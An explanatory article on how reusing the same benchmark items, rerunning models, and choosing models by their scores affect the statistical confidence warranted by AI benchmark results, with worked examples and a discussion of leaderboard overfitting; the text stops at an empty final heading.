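# How repeated evaluation on the same data affects confidence in benchmark results

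## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. Because the set is fixed, anyone can run it again on the same model, a slightly retrained version, a competitor's model, or every new release for years. These later scores often provide only partly new evidence, and sometimes none, though readers tend to treat each one as entirely new. To judge how much a repeated test adds, we first need to know what a single score supports.

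GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, in which a model's short answer counts as right if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to separate the task (answering those problems) and the metric (exact matching) from what the benchmark's makers wanted to measure, which is multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) notes that users and policymakers care about whether a system can do mathematics, and not much about how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Concluding from a score that a system can do mathematics takes two inferences, first from the benchmark's items to all items of that kind, and then from performance on those items to an ability.

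### From 200 items to all items of the kind

A model that gets 120 of a test's 200 items right scores 60%. That score almost completely describes how the model did on those items, but it is only an estimate of how the model would do on others of the same kind, because a different test-writer working to the same brief would have produced a different 200. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the items in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar items. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

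The part of a score's error that comes from which items happen to be in the test is item-sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes it tractable with one supposition, that the items came at random from an endless, unseen supply of similar items. For items that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from the rate the model would reach on the whole supply) is then

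√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. With p = 0.6 and n = 200 this is √(0.24/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 53% to 67%. The figure covers both the luck of the draw between items and the variation within an item, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run.

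The formula assumes that items are drawn independently, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably miss several of its questions. For one set of real results on DROP, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points allowing for the grouping. Suppose the 200 items in the invented test were really 40 passages with five questions each, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong. The test would then provide only 40 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 7.7 points instead of 3.5.

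Few benchmarks also meet the formula's assumption that items are drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling to choose items, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their example of what can go wrong is a benchmark built from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A standard error does not account for this kind of problem, so for most benchmarks it is safer to treat 3.5 points as roughly the minimum error.

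Even the smallest error can make many rankings uncertain. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, re-analyzes a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

### From items of the kind to an ability

This inference is harder to quantify. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that scores well on legal questions where the test supplies the relevant texts. The result fits "general legal reasoning", but it fits "answering legal questions about a supplied text" equally well, and also "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict the same results on every item in the test and differ only when the model is asked to find the current law. More questions of the same narrow kind may not help distinguish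 them, which limits what retesting can establish, even with new questions.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) used 53 models and 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. For example, accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. For capability concepts such as knowledge and reasoning, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as benchmarks with the same label, which makes it doubtful that the labels pick out different abilities. A benchmark's name is therefore poor evidence of what its scores show. Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, however, since two tests of "bias" may each measure something real but different.

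### When a score has to support a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Some of these evaluations are trials with human participants, but many are ordinary benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that one developer used four named benchmarks to test for weapons-relevant capabilities in biology and chemistry.

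Developers cite the results because their own rules call for using them in decisions about a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, assess whether a model has any of them, and use the answer in deciding what to do next. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve developers with published safety policies by December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. A low score can therefore help justify a release by supporting a rule-out claim, which is a claim that test results show a model lacks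 a capability of concern. Google's framework also allows repeated testing with lighter versions of the original tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that later versions of a model are still below those levels.

Comparing a score with a fixed threshold can suggest more precision than the score has. In *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ask whether, if the threshold of concern were 25% correct, anyone would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. To judge such a case, one needs to know how probable it is that the model's true rate lies on the wrong side of the threshold, which the score alone doesn't show.

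### Weighing the 120 right answers

Suppose that the 200 items test for a capability of this sort, and that a true success rate of 70% would be above the threshold of concern while 55% would be below it. Bayes' rule shows how the result should shift belief between the two. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one hypothesis is than its rival before the result is known, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the first hypothesis is true than if the rival is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, the evidence affects the comparison only through the likelihood ratio.

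The arithmetic goes item by item. A wrong answer has a 45% chance if the true rate is 55% and a 30% chance if it is 70%, so each wrong answer favours 55% by a factor of 1.5. Each right answer favours 70% by a factor of 0.70/0.55, about 1.27. With 80 wrong and 120 right, the ratio in favour of 55% is

(0.45/0.30)^80 × (0.55/0.70)^120 ≈ 33

Someone who started with even odds should now favor 55% by about 33 to 1, which leaves about a 3% chance that the true rate is 70%. Someone who started at 10 to 1 for 70%, perhaps because the model had done well at related tasks, should update by the same ratio and still give 70% about a 23% chance.

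Multiplying across items is valid only if the items are independent, which the standard error also assumes. The result also depends on which two hypotheses are compared. A true rate of 65% fits a score of 120 out of 200 almost exactly as well as 55% does, so odds of 33 to 1 favoring 55% over 70% are no reason to dismiss 65%.

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the score. Turning one wrong answer into a right one changes it by a factor of about 1.9. At 125 right answers, the evidence is close to neutral, favouring 55% by 1.3 to 1. At 130, it favours 70% by about 19 to 1. Ten items in 200 are enough to reverse the conclusion, so even fairly small distortions from reusing a test deserve attention.

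### Four things "the same data" can mean

Suppose a second report also gives a score of 60% and states that it is based on the same data. How much this should change a reader's confidence in the score depends on what "the same data" means.

A second report of a score may be based on the same outputs as the first. For example, someone may re-mark the 200 stored answers, or a company blog and a leaderboard may both quote the same run. The model has answered no new questions since the first report, so unless the re-marking reveals an error, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

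Repeated evaluation may mean rerunning the same model on the same items. The answers can vary from run to run, so a rerun helps to show whether 120 was higher than the model usually scores on this test, but not whether the 200 items happened to be easier than a typical sample.

A third possibility is to test a new model, such as the first one's successor, on the same items. This provides evidence about the successor, which nobody had tested before. But if the sampled items happened to be easy, they will probably inflate both models' scores. The earlier score may also have influenced the choices the successor's developers made. Reynolds warns against treating thirty-two comparisons among related models on shared benchmarks as thirty-two independent replications.

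The report may instead be based on new items of the same kind, which are not strictly "the same data". Adding 200 items from the same source reduces the item-sampling error, which the other kinds of repeat do not. If the new items are independent of the first 200, their likelihood ratio can be multiplied by the first without adjustment.

Reuse can weaken a result in three ways. Double counting means treating reports that share a source as independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) notes that a verbatim copy adds no precision. Selection means choosing a model, a prompt or a training method because it did well on the benchmark's items. The benchmark is then no longer a fresh sample that plays no part in development, which *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes as its proper role. Contamination means that information about the answers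 reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key.

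## Working out how much a repeated test adds

The 200-item test produced 120 right answers, so a copy of the result will also show 120, whether the model's true rate is 55% or 70%. The copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds favoring 55% over 70% at 33 to 1.

A reader who mistakes the copy for a second test multiplies the odds by 33 again. The odds become about 1,090 to 1, and the chance that the true rate is 70% falls from 3% to 0.09%, even though the model has answered no new questions. Someone who started at 10 to 1 in favour of 70% and made the same mistake would put the chance of 70% at 0.9%, when it should be 23%.

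Double counting usually happens when several documents report the same test. For example, a developer announces a score in a launch post and repeats it in the technical report. A leaderboard copies the developer's figure, a newspaper cites the leaderboard, and a briefing for officials then lists four sources that agree, although the model was tested only once. Readers can avoid this by counting test runs instead of reports, which means finding out who ran each test, when, and on which version of the model.

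### Marking the same answers again

Marking the stored answers a second time only shows whether the first marking was right, but that can matter a good deal. If the second marker finds five correct answers that the first had marked wrong, the count rises to 125 and the odds against 70% fall from 33:1 to 1.3:1. The corrected count replaces the old one, and the reader recalculates the ratio from it. Multiplying the two ratios together would again count the same answers twice. If the second marker agrees with the first on every answer, the odds stay at 33:1, and the reader has a little more reason to trust the count of 120.

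Marking the same answers again reveals little when a test is multiple-choice and has an answer key. It can reveal more on the many newer tests that have no key and use another AI model to judge the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much the judging affected scores on AILuminate, a benchmark of whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. Three AI judges graded 141 stored responses from four chatbots. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation from asking the same judge the same thing again accounted for less than 0.5%.

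Re-marking by the same AI judge is close to worthless, while re-marking by a different judge may expose the largest error in the result. Messing projected that using three judges, each with three wordings of the marking instructions, would roughly halve the standard error of a single judge's verdict. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Judges that agree can still all be wrong, and detecting this requires answers labelled by humans.

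### Running the same model on the same items

A rerun generates new answers, so its likelihood ratio isn't 1, but it isn't 33 either. To find the ratio, we need to split the score's error into the part that reruns reduce and the part they don't.

Suppose each item j has its own success rate pⱼ, the share of runs in which the model would get that item right. Most of these rates are near 0 or 1. Let B be the variance of the rates between items. Let W be the average across items of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to item j.

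Now run every item m times and average the answers to each. The average for item j varies around pⱼ with variance pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/m, because the m answers are independent once the item is fixed. Across items this comes to W/m. The rates themselves contribute B, since a different draw of items would have brought different rates. The two parts add, and averaging over n independently drawn items divides the total by n:

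Var = (B + W/m) / n

Adding runs reduces W's contribution but not B's, while adding items reduces both. Miller uses the same split to advise testers to stop repeating once W/m is small compared with B.

Suppose the 200-item test has B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. These sum to 0.24, which equals the 0.6 × 0.4 used to calculate the original standard error, so the standard error of a single run is still 3.5 points.

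| Items | Runs of each item | Answers generated | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

Running a 200-item test ten times takes as many answers as running a 2,000-item test once, but the longer test is more than twice as precise.

The table can also be used to update the odds roughly. Ten runs of 200 items are as precise as a single run of about 286, and even unlimited runs are only as precise as a single run of 300. If the average stays at 60%, a second run raises the odds against 70% from 33 to 1 to about 67 to 1. Ten runs raise them to about 150 to 1, and further runs can't raise them above about 190 to 1. Wrongly treating the runs as separate tests would multiply the odds by 33 with each run, giving more than a quadrillion to 1 after ten.

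Pooling is a less obvious version of this error. A tester with ten runs of 200 items has 2,000 answers, and may put 2,000 into the standard-error formula as if each answer came from a different item. This gives 1.1 points, which is much too small for a claim about items of this kind in general, where the correct standard error is 2.9. But 1.1 is too large for a claim about these particular 200 items, because the choice of items is then not a source of error. The variance in that case is W/(mn), and the standard error is 0.6.

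Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same two-way error in real results. They ran 16 models five times each, with two prompts, on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of automatically checked programming exercises. Pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too small to show which model was better.

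Their main result is that even unlimited reruns would narrow the typical model's interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. For the 200-item test, the figure is 18%. The gains are limited because about 80% of problems came out the same way in all five runs, which left little variation within problems to average away. The experiment used a low temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random. At higher temperatures, W is larger and reruns help more. Miller works through an example in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where unlimited reruns would cut the standard error by about 42%.

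Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much reruns help. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's statistical work on benchmarks, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the reverse was true, so reruns would help more there. A tester cannot tell from one run which case applies, because a single answer per item does not separate B from W. Zhou and colleagues think this is the best reason to repeat a test, and recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

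Miller warns against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between runs. His example is a true-or-false test on which the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so every rate becomes exactly 0 or 1. W falls to 0, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Reruns then agree perfectly, but the score is no more precise than the score from a single run at the original temperature.

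Error bars that come only from reruns also leave out the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for publishing error bars of this kind. They would be adequate if people cared only about those particular tasks, as in Wang's example of a driving-theory exam with a published list of questions.

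Whether to spend a budget on runs or on items comes down to their prices. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per item as

m = √( (W/B) × (cost of one more item / cost of one more answer) )

On the 200-item test, W/B is one half. If writing and checking an item costs as much as 50 answers from the model, five runs per item is best. If items are free, as when a large bank already exists, one run each is best. Messing similarly found that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for AI models, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used the same number of calls to cover more questions first. Once the questions ran out, varying the wording of the prompt still reduced the error.

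The split also helps detect double counting. Two separate runs of the example test would typically differ by five or six right answers, and would match exactly only about 7% of the time. If two reports both give exactly 120 out of 200, they are more likely to describe the same run than a successful replication, unless the tester had removed the randomness.

### A new model on the old items

Suppose the developer now releases a successor, which gets 132 of the same 200 items right, or 66%. The old items are much better for measuring how much the successor improves on its predecessor than for measuring how good it is.

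If the two models had sat different tests of 200 items, the standard error of the 6-point gap would combine both models' errors and come to 4.8 points. A gap of 6 would then be unremarkable, since one test might simply have been easier. On shared items that explanation is not available. We can compare the models item by item, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Say the results were these:

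| | Successor right | Successor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 108 | 12 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 56 |

The models had the same result on 164 of the 200 items, so the gap comes entirely from the other 36. Only the successor got 24 of these right, and only the old model got the other 12 right. The standard error is calculated by scoring each item +1 if only the successor got it right, −1 if only the old model did, and 0 otherwise. Dividing the variance of these scores by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from just above zero to about 12 points, compared with about −3 to 15 if the models had taken separate tests.

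Miller gives the general rule:

SE(gap)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂

Here r is the correlation between the two models' item scores, about 0.62 in the example. The more the same items are hard for both models, the more precise the comparison. This requires only that the developer keep the item-level results and publish or share them, since r can't be calculated from the two headline percentages alone.

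Reruns become valuable again when two models are compared on the same items. For a single model's score, the differences between items were the larger source of error. Pairing cancels most of those differences but leaves the run-to-run variation, which the two models do not share. If the successor also has W = 0.08, ten runs of each model would cut the standard error of the gap from 3.0 points to 1.3. Wang reports this pattern for many benchmarks and pairs of models, at ordinary temperatures. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 points to distinguish a model scoring about 50% from another. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

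None of this makes the 66% itself more trustworthy. If the 200 items happen to be easier than typical and raise both models' scores by about 3 points, the gap of 6 points is still right, but the true levels are 57% and 63%. Testing a third and a fourth successor on the same items would measure the improvements accurately, but the scores would still be too high, and consistent improvements would not be evidence that the scores were right. This matters whenever a score is compared with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 65%, the relevant standard error for the successor is still about 3.3 points, however well the developer has measured its lead over the old model.

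A statistical model of the results can keep track of the shared error. HiBayES, the framework from Luettgau and colleagues, does this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, meaning one that estimates quantities at several levels (models, groups of tasks, single tasks) together and lets each estimate draw on the others. Cut down to the present example, it would be

logit(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + eⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i gets item j right, aᵢ is the model's ability and eⱼ is the item's easiness. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns a probability into a number that can take any value, so that abilities and easiness simply add.

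The easiness values eⱼ are the same for both models, so if the draw was lucky, the whole set is a little too high for both. The analysis treats these values as draws from a wider distribution, so it cannot determine for certain whether a high score comes from an able model or an easy set. Each ability therefore keeps a wide range of plausible values. But the ranges are linked. If a₁ is lower than it looked, a₂ probably is too, so the difference between them has a much narrower range. A second run adds more answers with the same eⱼ, so the analysis does not count it as a second set of items.

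Luettgau and colleagues fitted a fuller version to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools. Four models attempted the tasks, generally ten times at each setting, giving 11,650 results. The equation has terms for the model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning the model did, and the individual task. The task term is the same for all four models. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1, much as in the LeetCode results. The equation fitted better when each combination of model, task and setting could have its own success probability, scattered around the predicted one.

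The method has this benefit only if it includes the item term. Two of the three worked examples in the HiBayES paper keep only the first run of each item and have no term for individual items, so they would miss any luck that two models shared. The method also still assumes that items are random draws, which evaluators cannot check from the scores alone. Luettgau and colleagues suggest an extension in which evaluators store their conclusions about a model and use them as the prior for its next test. If that test reuses old items, the prior already includes the luck from those items, and evaluators would count it twice unless they also stored the item estimates along with the abilities.

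### An old result and a new hypothesis

The likelihood ratio of 1 for rereading a result applies to hypotheses whose probabilities already take that result into account. But people also use old results to assess new hypotheses. Suppose 50 of the 200 items require long calculations, and the model got 27 of those wrong (54%) and 53 of the other 150 wrong (35%). Someone now proposes that long calculations are a particular weakness of this model. Can the answers support this new hypothesis, even though they are months old and everybody has seen the score?

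On a simple reading of Bayes' rule they cannot. Glymour (1996), in *Why I am not a Bayesian*, calls this the problem of old evidence, which he first raised in 1980. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If we already know E, its probability is 1, whatever else we suppose. Then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so P(H | E) equals P(H), and E does not raise the probability of any hypothesis H.

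Physicists do count data known before a theory was proposed as evidence for it. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, by an amount that Newton's theory did not explain. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy long before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Einstein considered this an important confirmation, and according to *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017), physicists still consider it the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

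Glymour himself suggested that the new information is the discovery that the theory entails the old fact, and the philosopher Daniel Garber built this into a modified probability theory. In the benchmark case, the person with the new hypothesis could update on discovering that it predicts the pattern of errors, but the errors themselves would still not confirm it. Howson objects that a fact of pure logic would then support a theory about the physical world, and that the proposal contradicts what physicists thought they were doing. Discovering the entailment may well have raised Einstein's confidence, but Mercury's orbit could still have been the evidence.

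Howson's alternative is to calculate the likelihood ratio from how probable each theory makes the observation, ignoring the fact that the observation has already been made. General relativity made Mercury's motion practically certain and the only rival made it extremely improbable, so the ratio is large whenever it is calculated. Howson had spent decades defending a version of Bayesianism in which probabilities are only personal degrees of belief, and Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, expresses some astonishment that he changed sides. There is no consensus on how serious the problem is. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes it to an elementary error in Glymour's argument. The philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann, quoted in the blog post *The problem of old evidence*, rank it among the most troubling challenges to Bayesian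 confirmation theory.

Howson's answer seems the most usable for someone rereading a test. The reader compares how probable the 27 and 53 errors are if long calculations are a special weakness with how probable they are if the model errs on 40% of items of every sort. With the best-fitting rates, the ratio is about 15 to 1 in favor of the weakness. The prior odds must not already reflect the pattern, which is hard to ensure once the reader has looked at the answers.

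Working out how much a test adds is even harder if the hypothesis came from the pattern being tested. This problem did not arise with Mercury's orbit, because Einstein did not use it to construct general relativity. Two people could reach the same claim about long calculations in different ways. A researcher might form it by studying a different model, then check it against the stored answers. An analyst might sort the stored answers by 40 features, such as topic, length and source, and report the feature with the biggest gap.

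The philosopher John Worrall thinks the date of the data is irrelevant and only this difference in how the two used it counts. In his view, evidence fully supports a theory if nobody adjusted the theory to fit it, a condition called use-novelty. The old answers therefore fully support the researcher's hypothesis, for the same reason that general relativity got full support from its evidence. Worrall also sees a use for the analyst's procedure. Adams and Le Verrier did good science when they took Newton's theory as given and inferred a planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Similarly, if we already accept that calculation length matters, we can fairly use the old answers to estimate how much. But they give the analyst little reason to accept that it matters in the first place.

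Howson would give a hypothesis that someone made up to explain a result lower prior odds than one with independent reasons behind it. If the analyst had no more reason to expect calculation length to matter than any of the other 39 features, prior odds of about 1 to 40 are reasonable. A ratio of 15 then gives the hypothesis a probability of about 27%, which is high enough to justify following up but too low to announce as a finding.

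Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks how easily the procedure would have produced such a finding if it were false. Her severity requirement, stated in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), is that a claim lacks warrant if little or nothing has been done to detect its flaws. The researcher checked one feature, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The analyst had 40 unrelated features to choose from, so at least one such gap would appear about 55% of the time even if the model had no special weakness. The analyst's claim therefore fails the requirement, even though it rests on the same 200 answers as the researcher's.

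In this example Howson and Mayo both end up cautious, but they disagree about stopping rules. Suppose a tester checks the results after 10 trials, then 20, then 30, and so on, and stops at the first statistically significant one. Mayo points out that this tester is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when there is no effect. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence lies only in the data observed, so the plan for stopping makes no difference. Mayo thinks the plan changes how much the result is worth. A reader who agrees with her needs to know how many times the tester checked, as well as the result.

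However, she rejects a general ban on using data twice. Police who search a database for a match to crime-scene DNA use the same data to find the suspect and to support the accusation. A wide search that turns up only one match strengthens the case, because the crime certainly happened and the matching procedure is reliable. Similarly, if a model's benchmark score drops overnight from 60% to 20%, chance variation between runs is not a plausible explanation. An engineer who searches the outputs and finds that the software cut off every failed answer in mid-sentence has found the cause, even though the hypothesis came entirely from the old data.

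## Correcting for choosing models by their test scores

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, runs each once on the 200-item test and announces the highest score. That score is probably too high, even if none of the variants has seen the answers, because choosing the highest score selects for luck with these particular items as well as for ability.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the variants' scores differ only by luck. Suppose every variant has a true rate of 60%, so each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of ten independent scores is then on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 standard errors above it.

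| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, independent errors (points) | The same, errors correlated at 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

The last column is more realistic, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same items. A correlation of 0.8 means that the variants share 80% of the variance in their errors. The shared error moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which variant wins. Only the remaining 20% does, and its standard error is √0.2 × 3.5, or about 1.5 points. The best of 100 variants then scores about 4 points too high instead of 9. The winner's score still includes the shared error, but that error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

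Subtracting 5 points from every best-of-ten score would be wrong, though. If one variant really is 20 points better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, and its score needs no correction. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell whether it needs correcting. Testing the winner again on new items removes any bias. A developer without new items can choose the winner on 100 of the 200 items and report its score on the other 100, which raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 4.9.

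### When earlier scores guide later choices

The table assumes that the developer fixed all the variants before seeing any scores. Developers more often test one variant and let its score influence what they build next. This is called adaptive reuse, and in the worst case it distorts the scores far more than choosing among fixed variants does.

For k models fixed in advance, the chance that any one score on n items is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is that wrong is at most k times as large. Keeping this chance small requires an ε of about √(log k / n), which grows slowly with the number of models. This argument does not apply if the developer chose the tenth model after seeing the first nine scores, because that model depends on the test items. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues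 (2015) posed the general problem of how many questions a data set can answer accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. They pointed out that if the answers are ordinary averages over the data, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

Smith (2017) compares the two cases in a survey of this research, *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The error grows as √(log k / n) when the questions are fixed and as √(k/n) when they are adaptive. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 2 and 10 points for k = 100 models and n = 10,000 items, and about 3 and 32 points for 1,000 models.

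A construction by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, shows where the larger figure comes from. They call it a boosting attack, and it needs no knowledge of the subject at all. Imagine that the 200 items are true-or-false questions and that a participant may submit answers as often as they like and see each score. The participant does the following:

1. Write 100 sets of answers by tossing a coin for every item.
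2. Submit them all and keep those that score at least 50%, which will be about half.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the sets kept.
4. Submit the result.

A random set of answers gets 100 items right on average, give or take 7. The sets that the participant keeps average about 105 or 106, so on a typical item each is right slightly more than half the time. Because all the kept sets share this small advantage, majority voting adds it up, while their random errors largely cancel. The combined set scores about 65% on the test but would score 50% on new items.

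Choosing the best single set out of 100 would have given about 59%. With 1,000 sets, the best one would score about 61% and the majority vote about 90%. The advantage grows in proportion to k while the noise grows only as √k, which is why the error depends on √k.

Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, so the attack needs just one adaptive step. Smith describes a more extreme case that needs only two questions. If the first answer can have unlimited decimal places, someone can design the first question so that the answer's digits encode the whole data set. The second question can then fit that data set perfectly.

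Ordinary data analysis can amount to choosing among random guesses by their test scores. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and another 10,000 set aside as a holdout. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random noise. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, which seems careful, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The holdout failed as a check because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

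These results describe what can happen, and the bounds are for the worst possible sequence of choices. Finding out whether heavily used benchmarks have errors this large requires empirical evidence.

### Announcing only clear improvements

All these failures depend on the participant learning something from every score. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard rule that reveals much less. The organizer sets a margin, say 2 points, and keeps a record of the best score announced so far. The organizer scores each new submission privately. If the score beats the record by more than the margin, the organizer announces it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin, and the rounded score becomes the new record. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old record.

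If the record is 60%, submissions that score 61% and 45% both get the reply "60%", while one that scores 62.7% gets "62%". Coin-toss answers now reveal very little, because a random set rarely beats the best of those before it. Among 1,000 random sets, only seven or eight would be expected to set a new record, even if any improvement counted.

The proof that this works is a counting argument. With a margin of η, the organizer can announce at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. To describe everything that a participant has learned, it is enough to list which submissions were improvements and what the announced scores were. There are therefore only about (k/η)^(1/η) possible histories, and each leads to one particular next submission. All the submissions that could ever arise form a list that was fixed before anyone drew the test items, and the argument for fixed models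 applies to the list. Its logarithm is about (1/η) log k, so the sampling error is about √(log k / (ηn)). A smaller margin makes the announced scores finer but the list longer. The two errors balance when the margin is about

(log k / n)^(1/3)

For 10,000 items and 100 submissions, this error bound is about 8 points, hardly better than the 10 points for an ordinary leaderboard. With 10,000 submissions it is still about 10 points, while an ordinary leaderboard no longer guarantees any accuracy. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can achieve a better error bound than √(log k / n) for k submissions and n items.

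The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Participants don't learn how close a failed attempt came, which may be just what they need to improve it. The guarantee also requires the items to be independent draws from the population of interest, as in the earlier calculations.

The number of items needed is a bigger obstacle. Zheng (2015) showed in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that the Ladder amounts to displaying each participant's best score at limited precision. If we ignore the logarithm, a precision of 10 points requires about 1,000 items and a precision of 1 point requires a million. By the same rule, the 200-item test would allow a precision of about 17 points, which is too coarse to separate 55% from 70%.

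Participants can also get around the rule by opening more accounts. Zheng's bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and someone who opens a new account for each submission is in effect using an ordinary leaderboard. Organizers could prevent this by keeping one record for everybody, or one for each rank, as Blum and Hardt suggest.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found that the Ladder can fail badly on small data sets even with one account. Their simulated attacker had 1,000 meaningless features and a leaderboard of about 40 cases. The attacker tried the features one at a time, kept the last one that produced an announced improvement, and then searched for a second feature to add to it. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed a squared error of about 0.4, although the expected error on new cases was about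 1. This result is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which gives no useful guarantee for 40 cases. The researchers propose announcing an average over random resamples of the test cases, which hides the small differences that the attacker relies on.

The Ladder seems to do little harm to ordinary participants. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using a version of the Ladder in which a significance test sets the margin. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, this tests whether the Ladder disrupts a normal contest but not whether it prevents overfitting. They add that developers who act only on clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

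### Answering with noise

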